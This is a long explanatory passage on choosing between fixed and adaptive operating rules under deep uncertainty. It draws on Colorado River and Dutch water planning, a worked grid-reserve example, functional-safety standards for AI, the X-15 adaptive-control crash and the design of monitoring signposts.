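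The analysts also translated the two conditions into climate terms. All the climate projections were at least 2 °F (1.1 °C) warmer, and the vulnerable futures were those with precipitation below 105% of the historical average. The basin would therefore need about 5% more rain and snow than in the past for the old rules to keep working.

The upper basin failed the test if it could not send an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream over any ten years. The conditions that made it fail appeared only in the climate-model futures. Analysts who had tested the rules only against nearly 1,250 years of past flows would have missed this vulnerability. An AI developer who tests a model only on held-back historical data runs the same risk with a much shorter record.

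Climate models supplied only 112 of the 1,959 flow sequences, or about 6%. A count of failed futures would therefore mostly reflect past conditions, and it can't be read as the probability of failure.

The study then tested four packages of conservation, water reuse, desalination and other measures. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and started the next measure on the list if these had dropped below set values. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A more environmentally focused package cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. In many plausible futures, no package was enough. In follow-on work, Bloom (2015) estimated that planners would probably need more drastic measures, such as water pricing and markets, if they thought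 a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely.

By late 2025 the river's reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty, according to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), and the states were still negotiating replacements for the operating guidelines that expire in 2026. This fits the study's warning, although a single outcome cannot validate a method that gives no probabilities. The states had known since 2012 which conditions would make their rules fail, but they still found it very hard to agree on new ones.

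### How much change a rule can bear

In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) first worked out how much climate change Dutch water management could withstand before it stopped meeting its objectives. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when that much change might occur. Studies of climate change usually work in the opposite order, starting with a scenario and then working out its effects.

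They looked at flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They found that climate change and rising seas were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the western Netherlands than to cause flooding. Policymakers also found it useful to have the uncertainty expressed as how many years the current strategy would last.

This order of work separates two questions that people often confuse, how much change a rule can bear and when that much change will occur. The first depends on the rule, its objectives and the physical system, while the second depends on forecasts, which analysts constantly revise. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Adaptation Turning Points* gives the example of a safety standard that fails once the sea has risen 0.2 metres above its 1990 level. Different sea-level projections give a range of dates for that failure, and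 a new projection changes those dates without changing the 0.2-metre threshold.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) call the date when an action stops meeting its objectives its "sell-by date" and argue that the estimate only has to be roughly right. Their example is a tipping point that arrives in about 50 years on average, in 40 at the earliest and in 60 at the latest. That is precise enough to plan a dike, but an error of ten years would make the estimate useless for a rule that might last only two.

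A tipping point also depends on what people are willing to accept. The Potsdam Institute points out that people can respond to a tipping point by relaxing the objective instead of changing the rule. Crossing a tipping point also need not be disastrous. A grid with 51 hours of shortage a year is hardly worse off than one with 49, but it has missed its target and will probably keep getting worse.

If several conditions matter at once, scenario discovery can help locate the tipping point. *Deep Uncertainty in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Branzk, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft, tested four sets of operating rules for reservoirs on the Zambezi River in 25,000 futures each. For three of the four, the tipping point came when average precipitation fell only about 3.5% below its historical level and the difference between wet and dry seasons was small. However, Branzk counted the worst 20% of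 outcomes as failures, so some runs had to fail however well the reservoirs performed. An operator would need to repeat the search with a fixed standard, such as a minimum supply of electricity.

### The limit for a 900-megawatt reserve

The invented grid is simple enough for an engineer to calculate its tipping point by hand. Suppose the forecast error (actual demand minus forecast demand) is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 300 megawatts. The error is then between -300 and 300 megawatts in about two-thirds of hours.

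The grid is short when the error exceeds 900 megawatts, which is three standard deviations. A normal variable does this with a probability of about 0.00135. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of short hours is

8,760 × 0.00135 ≈ 12

The operator tolerates 50, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0057. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.53 standard deviations with that probability. The rule therefore reaches its tipping point when 900 megawatts equals 2.53 standard deviations:

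900 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 356 megawatts

If the standard deviation of forecast errors grew by only 19%, from 300 to 356 megawatts, the grid would be short for four times as many hours, because extreme errors become more common much faster than typical errors grow. At 400 megawatts, a third higher than today, the grid would be short for about 107 hours a year, nine times as many as now.

Unlike the earlier steps, estimating when the rule will reach its tipping point requires a forecast. If the standard deviation grows by 40 megawatts a year, the rule reaches that point in (356 − 300) ÷ 40 = 1.4 years. At 20 megawatts a year it would take 2.8 years, and at 80 about eight months. If the operator needs 18 months to approve and install a new rule, then at 40 megawatts a year the work should already have begun, even though today's 12 hours are well below 50. The operator would also need time to detect the growth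 in noisy data.

The forecasts could also become biased. If demand is on average 100 megawatts higher than forecast, only 800 megawatts of reserve are left for the random part of the error, and the tipping point falls to a standard deviation of 316. With a bias of about 140 megawatts, today's random errors would be enough to break the rule. In general it fails when

bias + 2.53 × standard deviation > 900

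On a graph of bias against standard deviation, the boundary is a slanted line. An ordinary PRIM box has sides parallel to the axes, so it would either leave out some failures or include some successes. *REDS* (2019), a paper on scenario discovery methods, mentions a version of PRIM that can produce slanted boundaries. Here the formula gives the boundary without a search, but in a full grid simulation, an analyst who gets a poor box should consider whether two of the conditions trade off against each other.

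### Ranking rules by regret and by share of futures

Once analysts know where a rule fails, they usually want to compare it with another. One measure of robustness is the *share of futures* in which a rule is acceptable. Another is *regret*, which is how much worse a rule does in a given future than the best candidate for that future. Analysts often use minimax regret, which means choosing the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

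The best rule can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose rule A holds 900 megawatts at all times, while rule B holds less in calm weather and more when the forecast shows a storm. The table gives the short hours per year for both rules in five futures. The figures for A follow from the calculation above, and those for B are invented.

| Standard deviation of error (MW) | Short hours, A | Short hours, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
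|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| 320 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 16 |
| 340 | 36 | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| 350 | 44 | 55 | 0 | 11 |
| 400 | 107 | 60 | 47 | 0 |

Rule A stays within 50 hours in four futures out of five and rule B in three, so A has the larger share of acceptable futures. But A's maximum regret is 47 hours and B's is 18, so B is the better choice under minimax regret. An operator who can tolerate a bad year might reasonably prefer A, while one whose licence depends on avoiding a disaster might prefer B.

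A has the lower average regret, at 9.4 hours compared with 11.4 for B, but this result depends on which futures the analyst chose. Adding three more futures with a standard deviation of 400 would raise A's average regret to 23.5 hours and lower B's to about 7, even though the grid and the rules would be the same. A's share of acceptable futures would drop from 80% to 50%. Maximum regret would not change, but a single far-fetched future can decide a comparison based on it.

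Such reversals also occur in published work. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares ways of making decisions from uncertain estimates. Decisions that treated the estimates as exact came last when ranked by their worst outcome but second when ranked by maximum regret.

The choice between maximum and average regret sometimes matters less. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy, worked out the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret and the one with the smallest average regret both reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A policy that maximised expected welfare, with all 100 models treated as equally likely, reached net zero almost 30 years later.

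The main reason was that emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. Grid reserves have a similar asymmetry, since an hour of blackout usually costs far more than an hour of unused reserve. An operator should therefore be wary of any ranking based only on average performance.

Regret can reveal problems that a count of failures misses, as Bloom's work on the Colorado River shows. Keeping the current management had high regret in dry futures. Building every available project at once had high regret in wet futures because it would have wasted much of the money. Counting only water shortages would not have revealed that waste.

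### Failures that a simulation misses

A simulation can only reveal failures that its model can represent. The calculation for the 900-megawatt reserve assumed a normal distribution, which makes very large errors rare. They would be more common if the errors instead followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 300 megawatts. The expected number of short hours would then be about 51 a year instead of 12, and the rule would already be past its tipping point. An engineer who tested thousands of values for the standard deviation, but only with normal errors, would not discover this.

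The calculation also assumed that the whole reserve works. If 10% of it fails to start, the grid has only 810 megawatts of reserve and about 30 hours of shortage a year, and the tipping point falls from a standard deviation of 356 to 320. The worksheet listed this assumption as "reserve plants start when called", but the formula had no term for it. Reviewers should check that the simulation can include cases where each assumption on the worksheet is false. A model that tracked only the balance of supply and demand could not have found the high voltage that set off the Iberian blackout, however many futures it simulated.

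Using several models with different structures, as Rennels and colleagues did, is a partial remedy, but it helps only if the models are wrong in different ways. If every available grid model leaves out the same protection setting, none of them will reproduce a failure that depends on it.

Trained models are harder to test than fixed rules. The rule "hold 900 megawatts" does the same thing in every future, so an analyst can write it into a simulation in one line. A neural network that chooses a new reserve every hour may behave unpredictably outside the range of its training data. Analysts have to run the installed model itself, because a simplified version may behave differently under those conditions. Even then, the model's output at one unfamiliar point gives little information about nearby points. A model that chooses a sensible reserve at −15 °C might still choose a bad one at −17 °C.

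Scenario discovery works best if failures cluster in a few simple regions. In a physical system such as a reservoir they often do, since less water generally makes matters worse. A neural network can also fail in small, scattered pockets. If such a pocket takes up one in 10,000 of the possible futures, 1,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of hitting it. With the 23,508 runs used in the Colorado study, the chance would be about 90%, but one or two failures would be too few to describe with a box, and an analyst might dismiss them as glitches. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* recommends active learning, which uses earlier results to select the most useful further runs. This can map the edge of a known pocket efficiently, but it may never search near a pocket that no run has hit.

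## Choosing between a fixed rule and an adaptive one

Once a reviewer knows the conditions under which a rule fails, they must decide what should happen before those conditions arise. The operator can keep the rule fixed and add a safety margin, review it on set dates, revise it when a trigger fires, or let it learn continuously. The choice depends mainly on how fast conditions change, whether anyone can learn about the change in time, how much harm a wrong revision would do, whether the operator could undo it, and whether the rule needs a safety certificate.

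The need to adapt quickly often conflicts with the need to avoid dangerous errors. New data centres can change a grid's demand within months, which favours a rule that learns quickly. But if a wrong revision could black out a city, engineers will want to test each revision thoroughly first, which takes time.

### The case for leaving a rule fixed

A fixed rule is easy to test because it stays the same, but for an adaptive rule, engineers also have to test the procedure that changes it. If a rule has one parameter that can take ten values and may change every month, there are a trillion possible sequences of settings in a year. Most would be harmless, but nobody can test them all, and the order matters if each revision starts from the previous one.

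A fixed rule also builds up a service record. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes how manufacturers can use such records to show that safety equipment is reliable. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take a thousand units about 3.4 years. Lundteigen warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the earlier data. If engineers replaced the software every month, they would need about 41,000 identical units to collect 30 million hours before the next replacement.

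A fixed rule also helps other people predict what a system will do. Grid planners could calculate how much German solar power would switch off at 50.2 hertz because every inverter followed the same published rule. Inverters that learned their own settings might not have switched off together, but planners would have found it much harder to work out what they would all do in a disturbance.

The advantages of a fixed rule are greatest when the rule is a last line of defence, such as automatically disconnecting customers when grid frequency collapses. Such a rule acts rarely, so an adaptive version would have few real events to learn from, and a mistake could be disastrous. The advantages are smaller for a demand forecast, which people can compare with actual demand every hour.

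### What safety standards say about AI

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a pressure vessel before it bursts. The basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels, level 4 being the strictest, and rates engineering techniques for each level.

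The software part of the current edition, published in 2010, marks two relevant techniques "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4: AI for fault correction, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running. Lundteigen explains that the label is strong advice against a technique; a designer may still use it but should justify the choice. The AI entry is also narrow, since a trained model with frozen parameters need not correct faults or reconfigure anything. However, IEC (2010) sets requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software, and replacing a trained model would presumably count as a modification.

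A third edition is almost ready. Voting on the general part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and an industry group, the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. The new edition addresses AI by sorting software into classes, an approach that comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469:

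- *Class I*: engineers can develop and review the software using existing safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that fill the gap.
- *Class III*: nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment. The draft covers class I software, covers class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, and provides no route for class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might fit class I, while a neural network that retrains itself in service would probably belong in class II or III.

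The extra requirements were still in draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a volume of examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes. The last arrangement is probably the most useful for infrastructure, because engineers can certify a simple limit without certifying the AI behind it. But it depends on a well-chosen limit. In the Iberian blackout, protective settings disconnected generators one after another and made the voltage problem worse.

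Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) point out that existing functional-safety standards do not cover monitoring a model for drift or deciding when to retrain it. *AI and Functional safety*, their paper, proposes a design adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor checks the AI's outputs against a safe range and can restrict them or switch to a simpler backup. In this design, engineers retrain the AI offline and verify the new version before it replaces the old one. Even for a model that does not change, how to verify machine learning in safety-critical applications is an open question, according to Ladkin (2024) in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

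For now, an operator who needs a certificate has good reason to keep the model fixed between releases. The operator can still make scheduled or triggered revisions, because an assessor can examine each version before it enters service. Continuous learning is much harder to certify, unless the regulator approves a range of changes in advance and the operator can prove that the model stays within that range.

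### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. A small movement of its tail turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing in the thin air near the top of its flight. During a single flight, the controller therefore needed to vary its *gain*, which is how far it moved the tail in response to a given error.

One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set its own gain without measurements of the air. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the aircraft responded in nearly the same way across almost all conditions in which its tail was effective, and handling improved most during re-entry,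 when conditions varied most. Designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The report also lists two weaknesses. Pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise past the critical level, and the aircraft's motions then grew instead of dying away. This happened because the mechanical parts and electronics had limits that the simple theory left out.

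On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft up on its 65th flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing from a motor in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems. Adams reported fault lights, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel, but ground control kept assuring him that the flight looked good. Less than four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

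The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. The evidence indicates that he forgot to under an extremely heavy workload, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. Barshi and colleagues also blame managers for not requiring tests of the experiment at high altitude, and ground control for not aborting the flight. The original accident board put more weight on the pilot. According to NASA's history, the board cited distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo,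 but it too found that the adaptive controller caused the break-up.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The crash shows two hazards that an infrastructure AI could share: the controller relied on an indirect sign that its gain was right, and the fallback depended on an overloaded person remembering to select it. One crash with so many causes cannot show that adaptive control is generally more dangerous than fixed control.

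NASA (2015) describes a design for its Space Launch System, a large rocket, in which a fixed-gain controller provides most of the control. A simple adaptive part makes the controller respond more strongly if the rocket strays too far from its course, and less strongly if harmful oscillations appear. Engineers tested the design in 2013 on a fighter jet that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. A grid operator could copy this arrangement by letting an AI make small adjustments to a conventional reserve rule.

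### When a trend is worth following

An adaptive rule is useful only if it can distinguish lasting change from chance variation. Hydrologists have argued about this problem for years. Planners of dams and flood defences traditionally assumed *stationarity*, meaning that rivers vary within a fixed range. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly, Betancourt et al., 2008) argued that climate change had undermined this assumption and that planners should stop using it as their default.

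Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) replied in *Stationarity is undead* that a model with a trend has more parameters to estimate, often from a short record, and that the extra uncertainty can cancel any improvement. They did not deny that rivers change, and they recommended trend models when analysts understand the mechanism behind the change. Otherwise, they preferred a stationary model with an honest account of its uncertainty.

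A simple calculation shows how ignoring a real trend can give better predictions. Suppose an engineer has *n* yearly measurements that follow a straight-line trend plus independent random noise with standard deviation *s*. The engineer wants to predict the average level at a time *d* years from the middle of the record. Ignoring a trend of *b* per year causes an error of *b* × *d*. Fitting the trend causes a typical error of *d* times the standard error of the slope, which is

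standard error = *s* × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

The errors of both methods include *d* and the same uncertainty about the average of the record, so the constant has the smaller mean squared error whenever the true trend is smaller than the standard error of the estimated trend.

With 30 years of flood peaks and noise equal to 30% of the average peak, the fitted trend has a standard error of about 0.63% of that average per year. A real trend of 0.5% a year would raise floods by 25% at a point 50 years from the middle of the record, which is enough to matter in dam design. But the estimate of that rise would typically be off by about 32% of the average peak. The fitted trend is even less reliable if wet years tend to follow wet years, as they do on many rivers.

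This means that a short record is a poor reason to trust a particular trend, and that a fixed design with a margin may be safer than one that follows the estimate. It doesn't justify building for the old average, because mean squared error doesn't account for the greater danger of a dam that is too small. The case for following the trend is much stronger if physics also predicts it.

Power grids provide data much faster than rivers, which have one flood peak a year. If daily forecast errors are roughly independent, an engineer could use a year of them to estimate a standard deviation of 300 megawatts with a standard error of about 11 megawatts. Growth of 40 megawatts a year would usually become visible within a year or two. A method that is reckless for predicting floods could therefore be sensible for forecasting demand.

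### Reviewing a rule on a schedule

A scheduled review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right signpost in advance. It also gives others a date to plan around, which is why suppliers in Texas value annual reserve requirements.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used an adaptive rule to regulate duck hunting since 1995. Managers monitor the birds, update the weight they give to competing population models and set quotas each year (Chapman, Xu et al., 2023, *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*). Annual revision makes sense here because the next year's quota can correct many mistakes before they do lasting harm.

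However, the models leave out climate change, and Chapman and colleagues report that this is starting to limit the method. Changing the models' weights doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. Chapman and colleagues also describe a different limitation on the Tallapoosa River in the south-eastern United States, where managers spent almost a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower dam. The formal model reduced the river to three possible states and four possible flow patterns, and the best way to run the dam remains controversial. Even yearly reviews can fail to examine the form of the rule.

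Periodic revision can also work for a neural network. In *Adaptive operation policies for reservoir management in a changing world*, Huang, Wu and colleagues simulated a proposed reservoir in Australia's Northern Territory. They optimised a neural network that decides how much water to release, and compared versions adapted to each decade's conditions with versions that stayed the same. The adaptive versions generally performed better, especially in a drier future with growing demand. The version adapted to the 2030s greatly reduced shortages by releasing more water, but it broke the storage limits slightly more often. The simulations show that good revisions can help, but not how risky a bad one would be.

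A review schedule works only if the review interval plus the lead time for approving and installing a new rule is shorter than the time a change takes to make the existing rule inadequate. The hypothetical grid AI would not meet this condition. With annual reviews and an 18-month lead time, a change that begins just after one review could go uncorrected for two and a half years, but at 40 megawatts of growth a year, the 900-megawatt reserve lasts only 1.4 years.

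### Waiting for evidence: the Mombasa dam

A rule that people revise only when a trigger fires stays fixed between revisions, so they can test and certify it like any other fixed rule. They also avoid paying for revisions that turn out to be unnecessary. Reservoir operators already use such rules, and planners can apply the same idea to the size of the reservoir.

*Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) studies a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models project that the region will get warmer, but they differ on whether it will get wetter or drier. The paper compares three options: a small dam holding 80 million cubic metres, which would cost $76.5 million; a large one holding 120 million, which would cost $99.2 million; and a flexible one that starts small and can be raised to the larger size.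 Raising the flexible dam later would cost $49.6 million, more than twice the cost of building the extra capacity at the start.

The value of the flexible dam depends on what planners will learn before they have to decide whether to raise it. To estimate this, the team used 21 climate-model runs and divided the century into 20-year periods. They considered many changes in temperature and rainfall that planners might observe in a period, and calculated a new forecast for each by giving more weight to the runs that matched it. A wet 20 years, for example, would make later shortages look less likely. The team then worked backwards from the end of the century to find the cheapest decision at each stage, including the cost of damage from water shortages, and tested the strategy in 1,000 simulated climates.

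| Case | Discount rate | Usual first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, dam only | 3% | Flexible dam, in 90% of simulations |
| Low demand, dam only | 0% | Large dam, in 80% |
| High demand, large dam plus desalination plant | 0% | Flexible desalination plant, in over 80% |

The discount rate matters because flexibility postpones spending. At 3% a year, $49.6 million spent in 20 years is equivalent to about $27 million today. Without discounting, the large dam looks like better value because it provides 50% more capacity for 30% more money. Desalination plants gain less from size, with 33% more capacity for 27% more money, so starting with a smaller plant adds little to the cost per unit of capacity.

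Planners expanded the infrastructure in no more than 10% of simulations. In the low-demand case with discounting, the small dam was cheaper than the large one in about 70% of simulations but much more expensive in the rest because of water shortages. Across a dry, a moderate and a wet climate, the maximum regret in this case was $77 million for the small dam, $19 million for the large one and $4 million for the flexible one.

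These results probably overstate the benefits of flexibility. The simulated planners always carry out the best available decision, whereas real ones may argue for years, as the Colorado River states have done. Fletcher and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a recent trend in river flow reflects climate change or short-term variation. They also assume that the set of climate models won't change, so the simulated planners can never discover that every model was wrong.

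Flexibility is worth much more in some places than in others. In *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, Fletcher (2018) studied water supply in Mombasa and desalination in Melbourne and Riyadh, and found that flexible planning reduced expected cost by 9–28%. How it compared with traditional robust designs varied considerably with factors such as economies of scale, the discount rate, the value of a reliable supply and how much of the uncertainty was random variation that observation could not remove. An operator therefore can't take 9–28% as the likely saving for an AI system, because the cost of a revision and the chance of learning something useful first will differ in each case.

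### Letting a rule learn continuously

Continuous learning is most attractive when conditions change faster than people can review a rule. When France's first coronavirus lockdown closed businesses and kept people at home in March 2020, electricity demand suddenly stopped following its usual pattern. Forecasting models that relied on the calendar, the weather and past demand performed badly, and an annual review would have come too late to correct them.

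*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) tests models that adjust themselves as new data arrive. One technique is the Kalman filter, which compares each forecast with the actual result and corrects the model's coefficients. The correction is larger when the coefficients are uncertain and smaller when the data are noisy. The researchers also used data from Italy, where lockdown had begun earlier, to anticipate the change in French demand. These methods had significantly smaller forecast errors than traditional models.

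The conditions favoured adaptation. Each forecast could be checked against actual demand almost immediately, and the next few observations could reverse a bad correction. The lockdown also had a known start date, so it was clear that the change was real. And because the model only produced forecasts, a scheduler or a fixed limit remained between it and the equipment.

A reserve rule is riskier because its failures are rare. Suppose the invented grid's AI recalculated the reserve every month from recent forecast errors, aiming for exactly 50 short hours a year. In a calm month, the standard deviation of those errors might fall from 300 to 250 megawatts, and the AI would cut the reserve to about 630 megawatts. If errors then returned to normal, the grid would be short at a rate of about 150 hours a year until the AI raised the reserve again. The calm month provided no evidence about forecast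 errors in a stormy one. A safety limit that kept the reserve above 900 megawatts would prevent this mistake and still let the AI add reserve when errors grew.

A model can also get better at handling change without learning after it is installed. Chapman and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy by trial and error, often over millions of simulated decisions. Developers can include droughts, equipment failures and shifting demand in the simulations, then freeze the strategy before installing it. The rule stays fixed and testable, but the training prepares it only for the kinds of change in the simulations. Chapman and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning, too, still has difficulty with systems under changing outside pressures.

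### Paying for a margin instead

An operator can sometimes avoid the whole problem by making the fixed rule more cautious. If the invented grid held 1,200 megawatts of reserve from the start instead of 900, its tipping point would move from a standard deviation of 356 megawatts to

1,200 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 474 megawatts

At 40 megawatts of growth a year, errors would take (474 − 300) ÷ 40 ≈ 4.4 years to reach it. If reserve costs $5 per megawatt per hour, also an invented figure, the additional cost is

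300 × 8,760 × $5 ≈ $13.1 million a year

The alternative is to start with a reserve of 900 megawatts and begin a revision on the first day, so that the reserve rises to 1,200 megawatts after 18 months. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast forecast errors grow.

| Growth in standard deviation | 900 MW lasts | 1,200 MW lasts | Revision arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW a year | 2.8 years | 8.7 years | 1.3 years early |
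| 40 MW a year | 1.4 years | 4.4 years | About a month late |
| 80 MW a year | 8 months | 2.2 years | About 10 months late |

At 40 megawatts a year, the two plans differ only in the first 18 months. Holding 1,200 megawatts for those months costs an additional $19.7 million, so if the revision costs $5 million, revising is $14.7 million cheaper. However, the grid would be short of power for about 44 hours with the smaller reserve and about two with the larger one. The larger reserve is therefore worth buying if avoiding an hour of shortage is worth more than about $350,000. The shortfall would average about 105 megawatts in those hours, so the break-even cost is roughly $3,300 per megawatt-hour. An operator who can buy emergency power for less than that should revise, while one who would have to cut off a hospital or a steelworks should probably pay for the larger reserve.

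The margin looks better if approval is unreliable. If the revision took three years instead of 18 months, the 900-megawatt rule would be past the tipping point for its last 19 months, and shortages would reach about 140 hours a year. The margin looks worse if the expected growth never comes, because the operator would then pay $13.1 million a year to avoid fewer than 12 hours of shortage, or more than $1 million per hour.

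There is also a cheaper compromise, which is to buy only enough margin to last until the revision arrives:

reserve = 2.53 × (300 + yearly growth × lead time)

With 40 megawatts of growth and a lead time of 1.5 years, this gives 911 megawatts, which costs about $0.5 million a year more than 900. Allowing for one more year of delay raises the figure to 1,012 megawatts, which costs $4.9 million a year more than 900. The larger figure keeps the rule within its 50-hour limit until a late revision arrives, and adds less than 40% of what the full margin would cost.

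A margin protects only against problems that more reserve can solve, so it wouldn't help with high voltage. It can also hide a change in progress. With 1,200 megawatts of reserve and a standard deviation of 400, the grid would be short for about 12 hours a year, the same as today with 900 megawatts and a standard deviation of 300. An operator who watched only the number of short hours could miss the increase in the standard deviation.

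### A decision table

The last two rows below are the best place to start, because a certificate or an irreversible consequence can rule out continuous learning even when conditions change fast. Every column assumes safety limits and a fallback. Different parts of one system can belong in different columns. In the invented grid, for example, a forecast that learns continuously could feed a reserve rule that people revise when a trigger fires, with a margin of about 100 megawatts to cover delays.

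| Condition | Fixed rule with a margin | Scheduled review | Revision on a trigger | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow enough for the margin to last as long as the rule | Slow enough to allow for the review interval plus the lead time | Irregular, but with more warning than the lead time | Too fast for people to approve each revision |
| Ability to learn in time | Poor, with any trend smaller than its standard error | Fair, but with no single reliable signpost | Good, with a signpost that moves before the rule fails | Very good, with frequent data and prompt results |
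| Cost of a wrong revision | Very high | Moderate, or high if there is time for full testing | High enough to justify waiting for evidence | Low, or kept low by safety limits |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are permanent | The next review can correct mistakes | Revisions are expensive to undo | Operators can restore the old version within minutes |
| Certification | Required, and slow to obtain | Required, with time to assess each version | Required, with time to assess each version | Not required for the part that learns |
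| Example | Emergency disconnection of customers | Annual reserve requirements | Raising a dam or replacing a grid model | Demand forecasts |

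## Choosing what to monitor

Hours of shortage are a late sign that a rule is failing. Other quantities shift earlier, but the operator has to choose them before the change begins. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) presents a method for choosing them, developed for Dutch water planning.

### Causes and results

An *environment signpost* tracks an outside cause, such as sea-level rise. A *performance signpost* tracks whether the plan is meeting its objectives, for example by measuring annual flood damage. On the invented grid, newly connected solar capacity is an environment signpost and hours of shortage are a performance signpost.

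Environment signposts tend to signal earlier because they are closer to the source of the change and fewer other things affect them. Flood damage depends on the sea, storms, the state of the dikes and where people have built, and many years can pass without a flood. Officials tend to find performance signposts more convincing, since they have to answer for flood damage and not for the global temperature. Haasnoot and colleagues also mention signposts for side effects and for opportunities, such as maintenance work that would make it cheaper to raise a dike at the same time.

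Raw measurements often need processing before they are useful. A river's flow on one day is a poor indicator of drought, so analysts use the summer average, which Haasnoot and colleagues call a *derivative* signpost. On the Dutch coast, wind shifts the average sea level from year to year, which makes the underlying rise harder to see. PreventionWeb describes a new method that reduces this problem by measuring the wind's influence more accurately.

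### Five criteria and five steps

Haasnoot and colleagues judge each signpost by five criteria:

- *measurable*: somebody can observe it;
- *timely*: it changes early enough to leave time for preparing and carrying out the next action;
- *reliable*: it rarely gives a false alarm or misses a real change;
- *convincing*: the people who must act trust the source and the science;
- *institutionally connected*: it fits the way some organisation with the power to act makes its decisions.

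Germany's solar capacity would have done well on the first four. Engineers could count it, it grew for years before the danger became serious, and they could compare it directly with the 3-gigawatt reserve. But no rule required anyone to act when capacity passed a given level.

The criteria often conflict. Extreme river flows matter most for flood defence, but they are so rare that a trend in them takes decades to detect. A trend in average flow can be detected sooner, so planners can use it as a proxy, although a sceptical minister may question its relevance to floods.

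The method itself has five steps:

1. List the plan's key decisions, tipping points and critical assumptions.
2. Identify developments that could force one of those decisions or break one of those assumptions.
3. Find signposts for each development, at the start, middle and end of the chain of causes.
4. Test whether each signpost would give a reliable signal in time.
5. Choose a combination that is also convincing.

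A worksheet of assumptions covers most of the first two steps. For the fourth, the Dutch team generated artificial weather and river records with a known trend and checked when a statistical test would detect it. In a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100, the test detected a growing shortfall of rain in half of the records by about 2025 to 2035, and a trend in average summer river flow by about 2035 to 2045. A reservoir that takes 15 years to build and must be ready by 2050 has to be started by 2035, so a signal in 2040 would come too late.

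The fifth step calls for a combination of signposts because the earliest one is seldom the most convincing. Several signposts that agree are also stronger evidence than one, unless they share a cause. For example, ten thermometers on one street don't provide ten independent measurements of a region's climate.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands started its Delta Programme in 2010 to prepare for floods and water shortages. About 60% of the country is vulnerable to flooding. The programme reviews its strategies every six years. Between reviews, a Signal Group watches for important changes and advises the Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme.

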